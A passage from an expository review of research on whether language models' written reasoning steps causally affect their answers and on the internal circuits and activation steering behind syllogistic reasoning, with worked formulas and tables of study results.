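Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. In the May 2026 version of their study, nearly 60 percent of the steps that Qwen3.6 35B wrote for a set of competition mathematics problems were decorative. The share was about 35 percent for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron 3 Super.

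About 40 to 70 percent of the steps in these three models had more than a negligible effect, but many of those effects were small. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, only 6.4 percent of the steps for a harder set of problems scored above 0.3. On everyday questions, a few steps also mattered a lot and most mattered little.

Nemotron 3 Super kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its reasoning steps was deleted, but quickly got worse when the highest-scoring steps were deleted. A smaller Nemotron model trained on shortened reasoning stayed at 88 percent accuracy while the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488. The researchers describe this as a 66 percent reduction, but those figures give 33 percent.

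Altering the written steps can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered the reasoning of 13 models on mathematics problems in five ways. Arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60 percent, while superfluous steps reduced it by at most 6 percent, so these models clearly used the content of the steps. Larger models lost much less accuracy to arithmetic errors, which could mean that they relied less on the written steps or that they detected the errors.

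Any test of this kind has a problem if the model notices the error. In the illustration, the altered minor premise contradicts the facts in the prompt, so a model might reject it and answer "theft" from the original facts. It would then get the same low score as a model that never used the premise. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models are mostly robust to changes in their chains of thought, but that the changes considerably affect how efficiently they reason. If a model writes another page to recover from an altered step, the step has affected its reasoning even though the answer stays the same. Zhao and colleagues prevent this written recovery by requiring an immediate answer, but the model can still reject the altered step without writing anything.

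### Redundant steps and ignored steps

A step may also have no effect because the model had already worked out the result. This is plausible for the stolen phone, since a strong model may apply the two-line statute before it writes anything. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps.

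Zhao and colleagues generally found fewer decorative steps in larger models. We might expect more if steps were decorative mainly because the model had already finished its work, since larger models can do more without writing. They also found that later steps tend to score higher, whereas a model that had finished early would have less use for those steps. This finding is weaker evidence, because later steps often state the answer and the model may just copy it.

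Altering the earlier steps only partly deals with redundancy. It removes the results that the model has written down, but the model can still work out the answer again from the question. The score records only changes in probability, so when the earlier steps are altered, a score close to zero does not show whether the model needed the step. If the original answer still has a probability of 0.95, the model did not need it. If the probability has dropped to 0.05 and restoring the correct step does not raise it, the model needed the step but did not use it.

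Zhao and colleagues gave models reasoning in which earlier steps had been altered but a later check was correct. Some models did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. The check wasn't redundant in these cases, because a model that already had the right result would have answered correctly without it. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity during the checks, they recovered the right answer in up to about 51 percent of such cases, so the check contained information the models could have used.

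When a step really is redundant, the model may still be following the premises of the problem, but the written reasoning doesn't accurately describe how it did so. An experimenter could test this by swapping "theft" and "fraud" in the statute in the prompt and asking for an answer with no written steps. If the answer changed to "fraud", that would show that the model can use the rule without writing it out. It wouldn't show that the model always does, but redundancy would then be a reasonable explanation for a decorative premise.

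Another approach is to make the steps harder to bypass. *Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) breaks a problem into small questions and gives the model only the earlier answers that each question depends on. In a syllogism, the last step would receive the two premises without the original story. Compared with the best alternative method, this made later predictions more sensitive to earlier steps, by 12 percentage points on average and up to 21, with competitive accuracy. SR-FoT hides less, because its last stage still receives the original question. However, a model that depends on a step when nothing else is available may not depend on its steps when it also has the rest of the problem.

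### Features shared by direct and reasoned answers

If a model has already worked out the answer before it writes, the same internal activity might support the answer with and without the written reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested for this in five small models. They had each model answer a question directly, and again after it had written a chain of thought. A tool called a sparse autoencoder then broke the model's activity at the point of answering into features, patterns that ideally each stand for one concept. The researchers identified the features active in both runs and removed them from the direct run:

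> Drop = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed)

The table gives the drop in percentage points, averaged across each model's layers. For the control in the last column, the researchers removed randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run.

| Model | Logic questions, shared features | Arithmetic questions, shared features | Arithmetic questions, unshared features |
|---|---|---|---|
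| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.2 | 16.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.2 | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.7 | 12.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.6 | 12.3 | 4.0 |

Removing unshared features had less effect on the logic questions too, but the arithmetic questions allow a fairer comparison. On the logic questions, the models had fewer unshared features than shared ones on average, so there were often too few unshared features to form a control group of the same size. Llama had about 13 shared features and only 4 unshared ones. On the arithmetic questions, every model except Llama had enough, and removing the shared features did about 2 to 7 times as much damage as removing unshared ones.

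Some of the shared features had little to do with the particular question. When Wang and colleagues left in place any feature that appeared in more than 90 percent of the logic questions, the drop shrank from 20 points to 6 for Llama but did not change for the two Qwen models.

Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence that a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the basis of the model's answer. The drop is at least evidence that the direct and reasoned answers share something, which counts against the idea that the reasoning text is unconnected to the answer. But it does not show that the text produced the answer. The researchers removed the features from a run without written reasoning, so the text could not have contributed to that answer. They got similar drops from the run with reasoning, but a model that reached its answer first and then wrote a matching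 argument could also use the same features in both runs.

The choice of questions favours that possibility. Wang and colleagues used only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed, so that any improvement from the written reasoning would not affect the measurement. This excludes the questions on which writing out the steps changed the answer, where the steps are most likely to have mattered.

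The study also compared its measure with older tests that alter the text. For Llama on the logic questions, inserting a mistake into the reasoning shifted the answer's score by 0.40 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while paraphrasing part of the reasoning shifted it by −0.04. The content of the written reasoning therefore seems to have affected Llama's answers, even though Llama had the smallest drop of the five models when it lost its shared features. Across individual questions, the correlation between that drop and the results of the text-altering tests was only about 0.10, so the size of the drop doesn't show whether a model used its written steps.

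### When writing out a proof helps

Another way to judge written steps is to test how well models trained to write them do on new problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a set of more than 23 million logical statements, each with a proof in the language Lean that it is true or false. They trained some models to write the proof and then the verdict, and others to give only the verdict. The training problems had proofs up to the median length, and the test problems had longer ones.

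The results depended on the shape of the task. The boule in the title, a round loaf, stands for a broad, shallow task with many different statements that each need few steps. The baguette stands for a narrow, deep task with less variety and longer proofs. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the broad tasks. Models that answered directly did better on the narrow ones, by as much as 50 percentage points on a task that used versions of the pigeonhole principle, the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must hold two pigeons.

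Models that wrote proofs generally made fewer outright errors about whether a statement was true, but on deep problems they often never reached a verdict, so the 50-point gap is not evidence that writing steps made them worse at logic. In its summary of the study (2026), the Kempner Institute says they fail because long reasoning dilutes the information the model needs. That explanation comes from a much simpler task with small models, and Tong and colleagues warn that the large models may fail for other reasons.

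The simpler task resembles a chain of syllogisms: if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C. The model has to say whether one item leads to another further along the chain. When there were many separate chains, models that answered directly did badly on distances longer than those in training, because they had learned associations specific to each chain. Models that listed the items in the chain first kept their accuracy. But these models gained less from added width. Doubling a model's width doubled the length of chain it could learn to judge directly, and multiplied the length it could handle with a written list by only about 1.4.

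This is better evidence that steps can matter than the gains from SR-FoT or SyLeR, because the test problems needed longer proofs than any in training and the associations that had worked in training were less useful. But when Tong and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, some that ended in the right verdict were invalid. The results also may not carry over to an ordinary chain of thought, because the models learned from fixed, formal proofs, whereas many reasoning models develop their own way of writing through trial and reward.

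## Evidence from inside the model

Altering a model's written steps tests whether its answer depends on them. Researchers can also keep the text fixed, alter the numbers the model computes while reading it, and observe the effect on the answer.

### Replacing one part of a computation

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model's weights are public, anyone can record an activation, overwrite it, and run the remaining layers with the new value.

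The usual experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect and call for different answers. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the altered prompt again but substitutes one head's activations from the original run. If the answer moves back towards the original one, that head carries some of the information that made the difference. A common score is:

> Recovery = (G after substitution − G altered) ÷ (G original − G altered)

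G measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the other. If G is 2 on the original prompt, −2 on the altered prompt and 1 after the substitution, the recovery is 0.75.

Editing a prompt affects every process that uses the edited words, while overwriting one head affects only what passes through that head. Overwriting can therefore separate mechanisms that give identical answers. For example, the lookup table and the small trained classifier from SemEval gave the same answers on the English test. Overwriting the figure of a syllogism would change the lookup-table program's verdict, but the classifier may have no component that stores the figure.

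### A circuit for "All A are B, all B are C"

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used this method to look for a circuit, a small set of components that together perform a task. Their task was to finish a syllogism of the form AAA-1:

> All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are ...

The model passes if it gives the predicate, "mortal", a higher probability than the middle term, "humans". With p for the predicate and m for the middle term, the strength of its preference is:

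> δ = logit(p) − logit(m) = log [P(p) ÷ P(m)]

A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. A positive δ means the model scores the predicate higher than the other answer. The other answer is also true, since "all men are humans" repeats the minor premise. The task therefore tests whether a model draws the new conclusion or repeats a premise.

To remove the influence of meaning, Kim and colleagues replaced the words with letters, as in "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are ...". They studied GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 345 million parameters. It favored C in 67 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50 percent. In the altered prompt, they changed the second B to a new letter. This breaks the link between the premises, so C no longer follows and B becomes the right answer.

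The substitutions pointed to a process with four stages:

1. Early heads recognise that "A are" has appeared before and push the model towards repeating the word that followed it, B.
2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises.
3. One head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the text, where the preference shifts from B to C.

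Kim and colleagues then tested the whole circuit by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts, so that the head could no longer respond to the current prompt. Doing this to the heads in the circuit weakened the preference for C, so the circuit was necessary. The preference remained intact when they averaged all the other heads instead, so the circuit was also sufficient. Both results held when numbers replaced the letters and when "each A is B" replaced "all A are B".

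The model used the same attention heads whichever letters filled the three places in the syllogism. Letters aren't associated with each other in ordinary text the way "men" and "mortal" are, so this is good evidence against pure word matching.

The circuit is weaker evidence of deduction, because it may implement a rule of thumb that excludes the term both premises share and answers with the remaining one. The shared term never belongs in the conclusion of a syllogism, so this rule works for every valid form. But it also completes "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are ..." with C, which is the mistake in the argument about mice and insects. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms, all valid, so we can't tell from their results whether the circuit would make this mistake.

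The results for those forms do support the account of the first stage. In eight of them, the first premise begins with the subject of the conclusion, so a model that repeats the premise arrives at the middle term. GPT-2 Medium averaged 29 percent on these eight and 53 percent on the other seven, where the first premise begins with the middle term and the model has nothing to repeat.

The circuit passed both tests in all four forms on which the model scored at least 60 percent. A threshold of 59 percent would have included a form in which the circuit failed the sufficiency test. The circuit also passed both tests in a form on which the model scored only 43 percent. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the model's usual preference, even if that preference is wrong.

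Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in other small models. Llama 3.2 1B, which answered every argument with letters correctly, suppressed the middle term in the same way. The two Qwen 2.5 models also suppressed it, but at the end of the text instead of at the predicate. Pythia 1B had a pattern like GPT-2's but scored only 30 percent, so having the circuit does not guarantee a correct answer.

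### How world knowledge enters

Kim and colleagues also ran the tests on arguments with real words. Some had true premises, like the one about mortal men, and others had false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The circuit was necessary for both kinds, but sufficient only when the premises were true. With false premises, the circuit alone did not restore the model's full preference for "blond".

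They attribute this to additional heads that hold knowledge of the world and contaminate the reasoning. The result fits only part of that explanation. Removing the extra heads weakened the preference for "blond", so some of them must have been helping. If they had only pulled the model away from unbelievable conclusions, removing them should have strengthened that preference.

A second test gives clearer evidence of contamination. The choice between "mortal" and "humans" should not depend on who the argument is about, so the researchers changed only the subject. With letters, this made almost no difference on average. With real words, δ fell by an average of 0.66, about three times its original value and enough to reverse the typical preference. The fall varied greatly between arguments.

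The subject therefore matters when the model knows the word. The test cannot show whether the model uses a fact about men or relies on how often "men" and "mortal" appear together in text, and only the second would be a surface cue.

### Validity and truth as directions

GPT-2 Medium is too weak to judge many syllogisms, so belief bias is easier to study in larger models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) examined ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether arguments were valid and, separately, whether single statements were true.

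A list of several thousand activations defines a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. The researchers recorded this point just before each answer and calculated the difference between two averages:

> v(validity) = mean before "valid" − mean before "invalid"
> v(plausibility) = mean before "true" − mean before "false"

Each result is a direction from one cluster of points to another. The researchers sorted the points by the model's own answers, correct or not, to capture what the model treated as valid or true.

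Adding such a direction to a model's activations is called steering. The researchers added the validity direction when a model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". In Qwen2.5 32B, this reversed nearly every answer when applied in the late layers and almost none when applied in the early layers.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align:

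> cos(u, v) = u·v ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the two models the study reports most fully, the similarity between validity and plausibility was 0.48 to 0.64. As controls, the researchers compared validity with harmlessness and with whether one category includes another. Those similarities were close to zero, from −0.17 to 0.13.

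Plausibility directions also reversed judgments of validity, and validity directions reversed judgments of truth. In nine of the ten models, more than 75 percent of answers could be reversed this way at one or more layers. Some effect of this kind follows from the geometry, because when two directions have a cosine of 0.6, moving a point along one also moves it 0.6 times as far along the other.

Steering experiments also need to compare each push with a random push of equal size. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a case in which different kinds of reasoning occupied separate regions of activation space, but steering between the regions had no more effect than the random push. The separation reflected the format of the tasks.

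Another explanation for the alignment is that "valid" and "true" both express approval. The researchers took the activations from just before the answer, when they may already represent a positive response such as "yes". Their controls show that not every pair of two-way questions produces aligned directions, but "harmless" and "harmful" don't mean yes and no. A better control would be an unrelated question with an approving answer, such as whether a word is spelled correctly.

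The link with behaviour is harder to explain away. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the content effect with a formula that gives zero for a model that always gives the same answer:

> Content effect = ½ [(VB − VU) + (IU − IB)]

As before, V and I stand for accuracy on valid and invalid arguments, and B and U for believable and unbelievable conclusions. When Qwen2.5 32B answered directly, its accuracy was as follows:

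| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The differences are 39.1 and 30.5 points, so the content effect is about 35 points, or 0.348 on the scale from −1 to 1 that the study uses. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a larger alignment went with a larger content effect:

> Predicted content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × alignment + 0.188 (if the model answers directly)

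With an alignment of 0.6, the formula predicts 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 for answers after step-by-step reasoning. Raising the alignment by 0.1 adds about 0.06. This slope is uncertain, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 1.01 per unit of alignment and the 57 combinations come from only ten models.

Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without reliably changing the alignment, so alignment can't be the whole explanation. For Qwen2.5 32B, the effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096. The two directions can apparently stay close while the model places each argument more accurately along them. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the alignment comes from training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises.

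The researchers also tried to undo the conflation by subtracting a model's average activations on truth questions from its average on validity questions, then adding 1.5 times the difference to the activations in one layer. This cut Qwen2.5 32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy only rose from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. Its mistakes were about as frequent as before but no longer depended much on belief. Qwen3 14B's accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5 to 96.7 percent, but the study also gives 96.7 percent as its accuracy with written steps, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

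### Steering towards the right answer

Other researchers have steered models with the more practical aim of making them better at logic. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, averaged a model's activations on syllogisms it judged correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. They then added a multiple of this difference, α, when the model judged new syllogisms:

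> steered activations = original activations + α × (mean when right − mean when wrong)

For two models, no fixed value of α improved on the unsteered model. The researchers therefore developed K-CAST, which chooses between α and −α for each argument. It compares the argument's activations with those of stored examples labeled valid or invalid, and bases the choice on the majority label among the nearest examples. The table gives results without solved examples in the prompt.

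| Model | Steering | Accuracy, before → after | Content effect, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fixed | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |

As with SemEval's measure, a response bias raises this content effect. A model that always gives the same answer would have an accuracy of 50 percent and a content effect of 50, and Llama 3.2 1B started close to both figures. Much of its improvement may have come from a reduction in this bias.

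The effect of α supports this reading. Negative values generally made models more accurate on valid arguments, and positive values on invalid ones. The steering direction thus seems to work partly by shifting answers toward "valid" or "invalid". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that an intervention can appear to repair a model's reasoning when it only changes how often the model gives each label.

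K-CAST steers the model in the right direction more often because it has its own classifier. It classifies each argument by comparing it with stored examples, then steers the model towards that verdict. The 15-point gain for Llama 3.2 3B shows that the model's activations contained information about validity that its answers did not fully use. But the nearest examples may have had the same argument form, in which case K-CAST resembles the lookup table from SemEval.

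The side effects of fixed steering differed between models. Perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased on English by 2 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, 4 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 9 percent for Gemma 2 9B. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, Llama and Qwen gained 3 or 4 points, but Gemma fell from 62 to 52 percent. If fixed steering had improved deduction in general, Gemma's ProntoQA score should not have fallen.

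Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took a different approach. They paired each syllogism with an abstract version, such as "All X need Y" for "All flowers need water". They then trained small networks, called Abstractors, to take a model's activations on the version with real words and predict suitable activations from abstract arguments. When the model judges a new argument, the method blends in the prediction:

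> steered activations = (1 − α) × original activations + α × predicted abstract activations

The strength α increases from zero at the start of the argument to its full value at the end. To score the six models, the researchers multiplied accuracy by a penalty for belief bias:

> Score = accuracy × (1 − |accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict|)

| Language of the arguments | Mean score before | Mean score after |
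|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

Accuracy rose less than these scores. For Qwen 2.5 7B in English, accuracy rose by 15 points, while the score rose from 50.8 to 95.4 because the difference between the two groups of arguments almost disappeared. The Abstractors trained only on English, so the gains in Chinese and Russian can't come from a list of English words. These gains suggest that the models represent arguments in different languages in partly similar ways.

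All six models did better on real arguments after steering than they did on abstract ones. Qwen 2.5 7B was right on about 96 percent of the real arguments after steering, compared with 83 percent of the abstract ones. If steering only removed the influence of content, a model should do about as well on both.

The Abstractors learned something about which arguments are valid, because training pulled each prediction towards an abstract argument that had the same validity and that the model had judged correctly, and pushed it away from one with the opposite validity. In a separate trial, the researchers built one Abstractor for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, and used the answer key to choose between them. Accuracy in the six widely used languages reached nearly 100 percent, which shows that blending in activations can determine the model's verdict. Training new Abstractors only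 on exact pairs, without validity labels, would show how much of the gain comes from abstraction.

The side effects fit the idea that the method suppresses content. Exam scores fell more in factual subjects such as geography than in subjects such as formal logic. Perplexity rose by no more than 5 percent at the chosen steering strengths. A user can switch the steering off for questions that need facts, but a legal case needs both facts and logic.

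### Rules and facts in larger models

A legal judgment has to select a rule and match it to facts, which finishing "all A are ..." does not require. In *A Implies B* (2024), researchers at Purdue University and Google studied a task a little closer to this:

> If either K or L holds, then so does M. If R holds, then so does S.
> K and R are true, and L is false.
> Is M true or false?

The model has to begin its answer with the relevant fact, "K is true". In Mistral 7B and in Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the researchers found four groups of attention heads that worked in sequence. The first group locates the relevant rule, the second passes it on, the third picks out the relevant facts, and the fourth determines the answer. In the 9B model, one head in the first group put over 85 percent of its attention on the conclusion of the correct rule, and its attention shifted when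 the question changed.

This resembles applying a major premise to a minor one, and a model that only associated letters with answers would not need to divide the work this way. But small three-layer models trained only on this task were nearly perfect without that division. They mixed the processing of facts with the writing of the answer.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) extended the method to written reasoning in five models with up to 30 billion parameters. At each written step, a model had to choose a premise, decide whether it needed another, and choose a rule. For each decision, about 3 percent of the attention heads were enough to recover most of the original behaviour. When the researchers switched off the most important heads for all three decisions, the models kept writing steps in the right format, but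 the reasoning broke down. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm.

The damage may have affected more than deduction. With ordinary written reasoning, accuracy on ProntoQA fell almost to zero. Guessing would score about 50 percent on its true-or-false questions, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Nguyen and colleagues report an example in which the model could no longer read the information in the problem. The models also had worked examples showing how to lay out each step, whereas a reasoning model writes without such a guide.

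Even heads that pass such tests may not carry the operation researchers attribute to them. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied heads that a Qwen model needed for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing the main head and then restoring its activations on the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which raised the score of the addition answer by 1.21. Activations from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something about the context in general. Researchers could test the syllogism circuit in a similar way by moving its signal for "this term appears twice" into an unrelated argument.

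None of these studies traced a legal judgment or followed a reasoning model's long chain of thought from beginning to end. A model could contain the syllogism circuit and still choose "theft" in some other way, just as knowledge about pilots and people affected GPT-2 from outside the circuit. To find out how a model decides the stolen-phone case, researchers could swap "theft" and "fraud" in the statute and look for the heads that carry the change to the answer. They could then copy the activity of those heads from each version of the statute into a prompt where a judge calls the case a fraud. If the model answered "fraud" both times, the judge's remark would have overridden the rule. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are public, which excludes the strongest commercial models.
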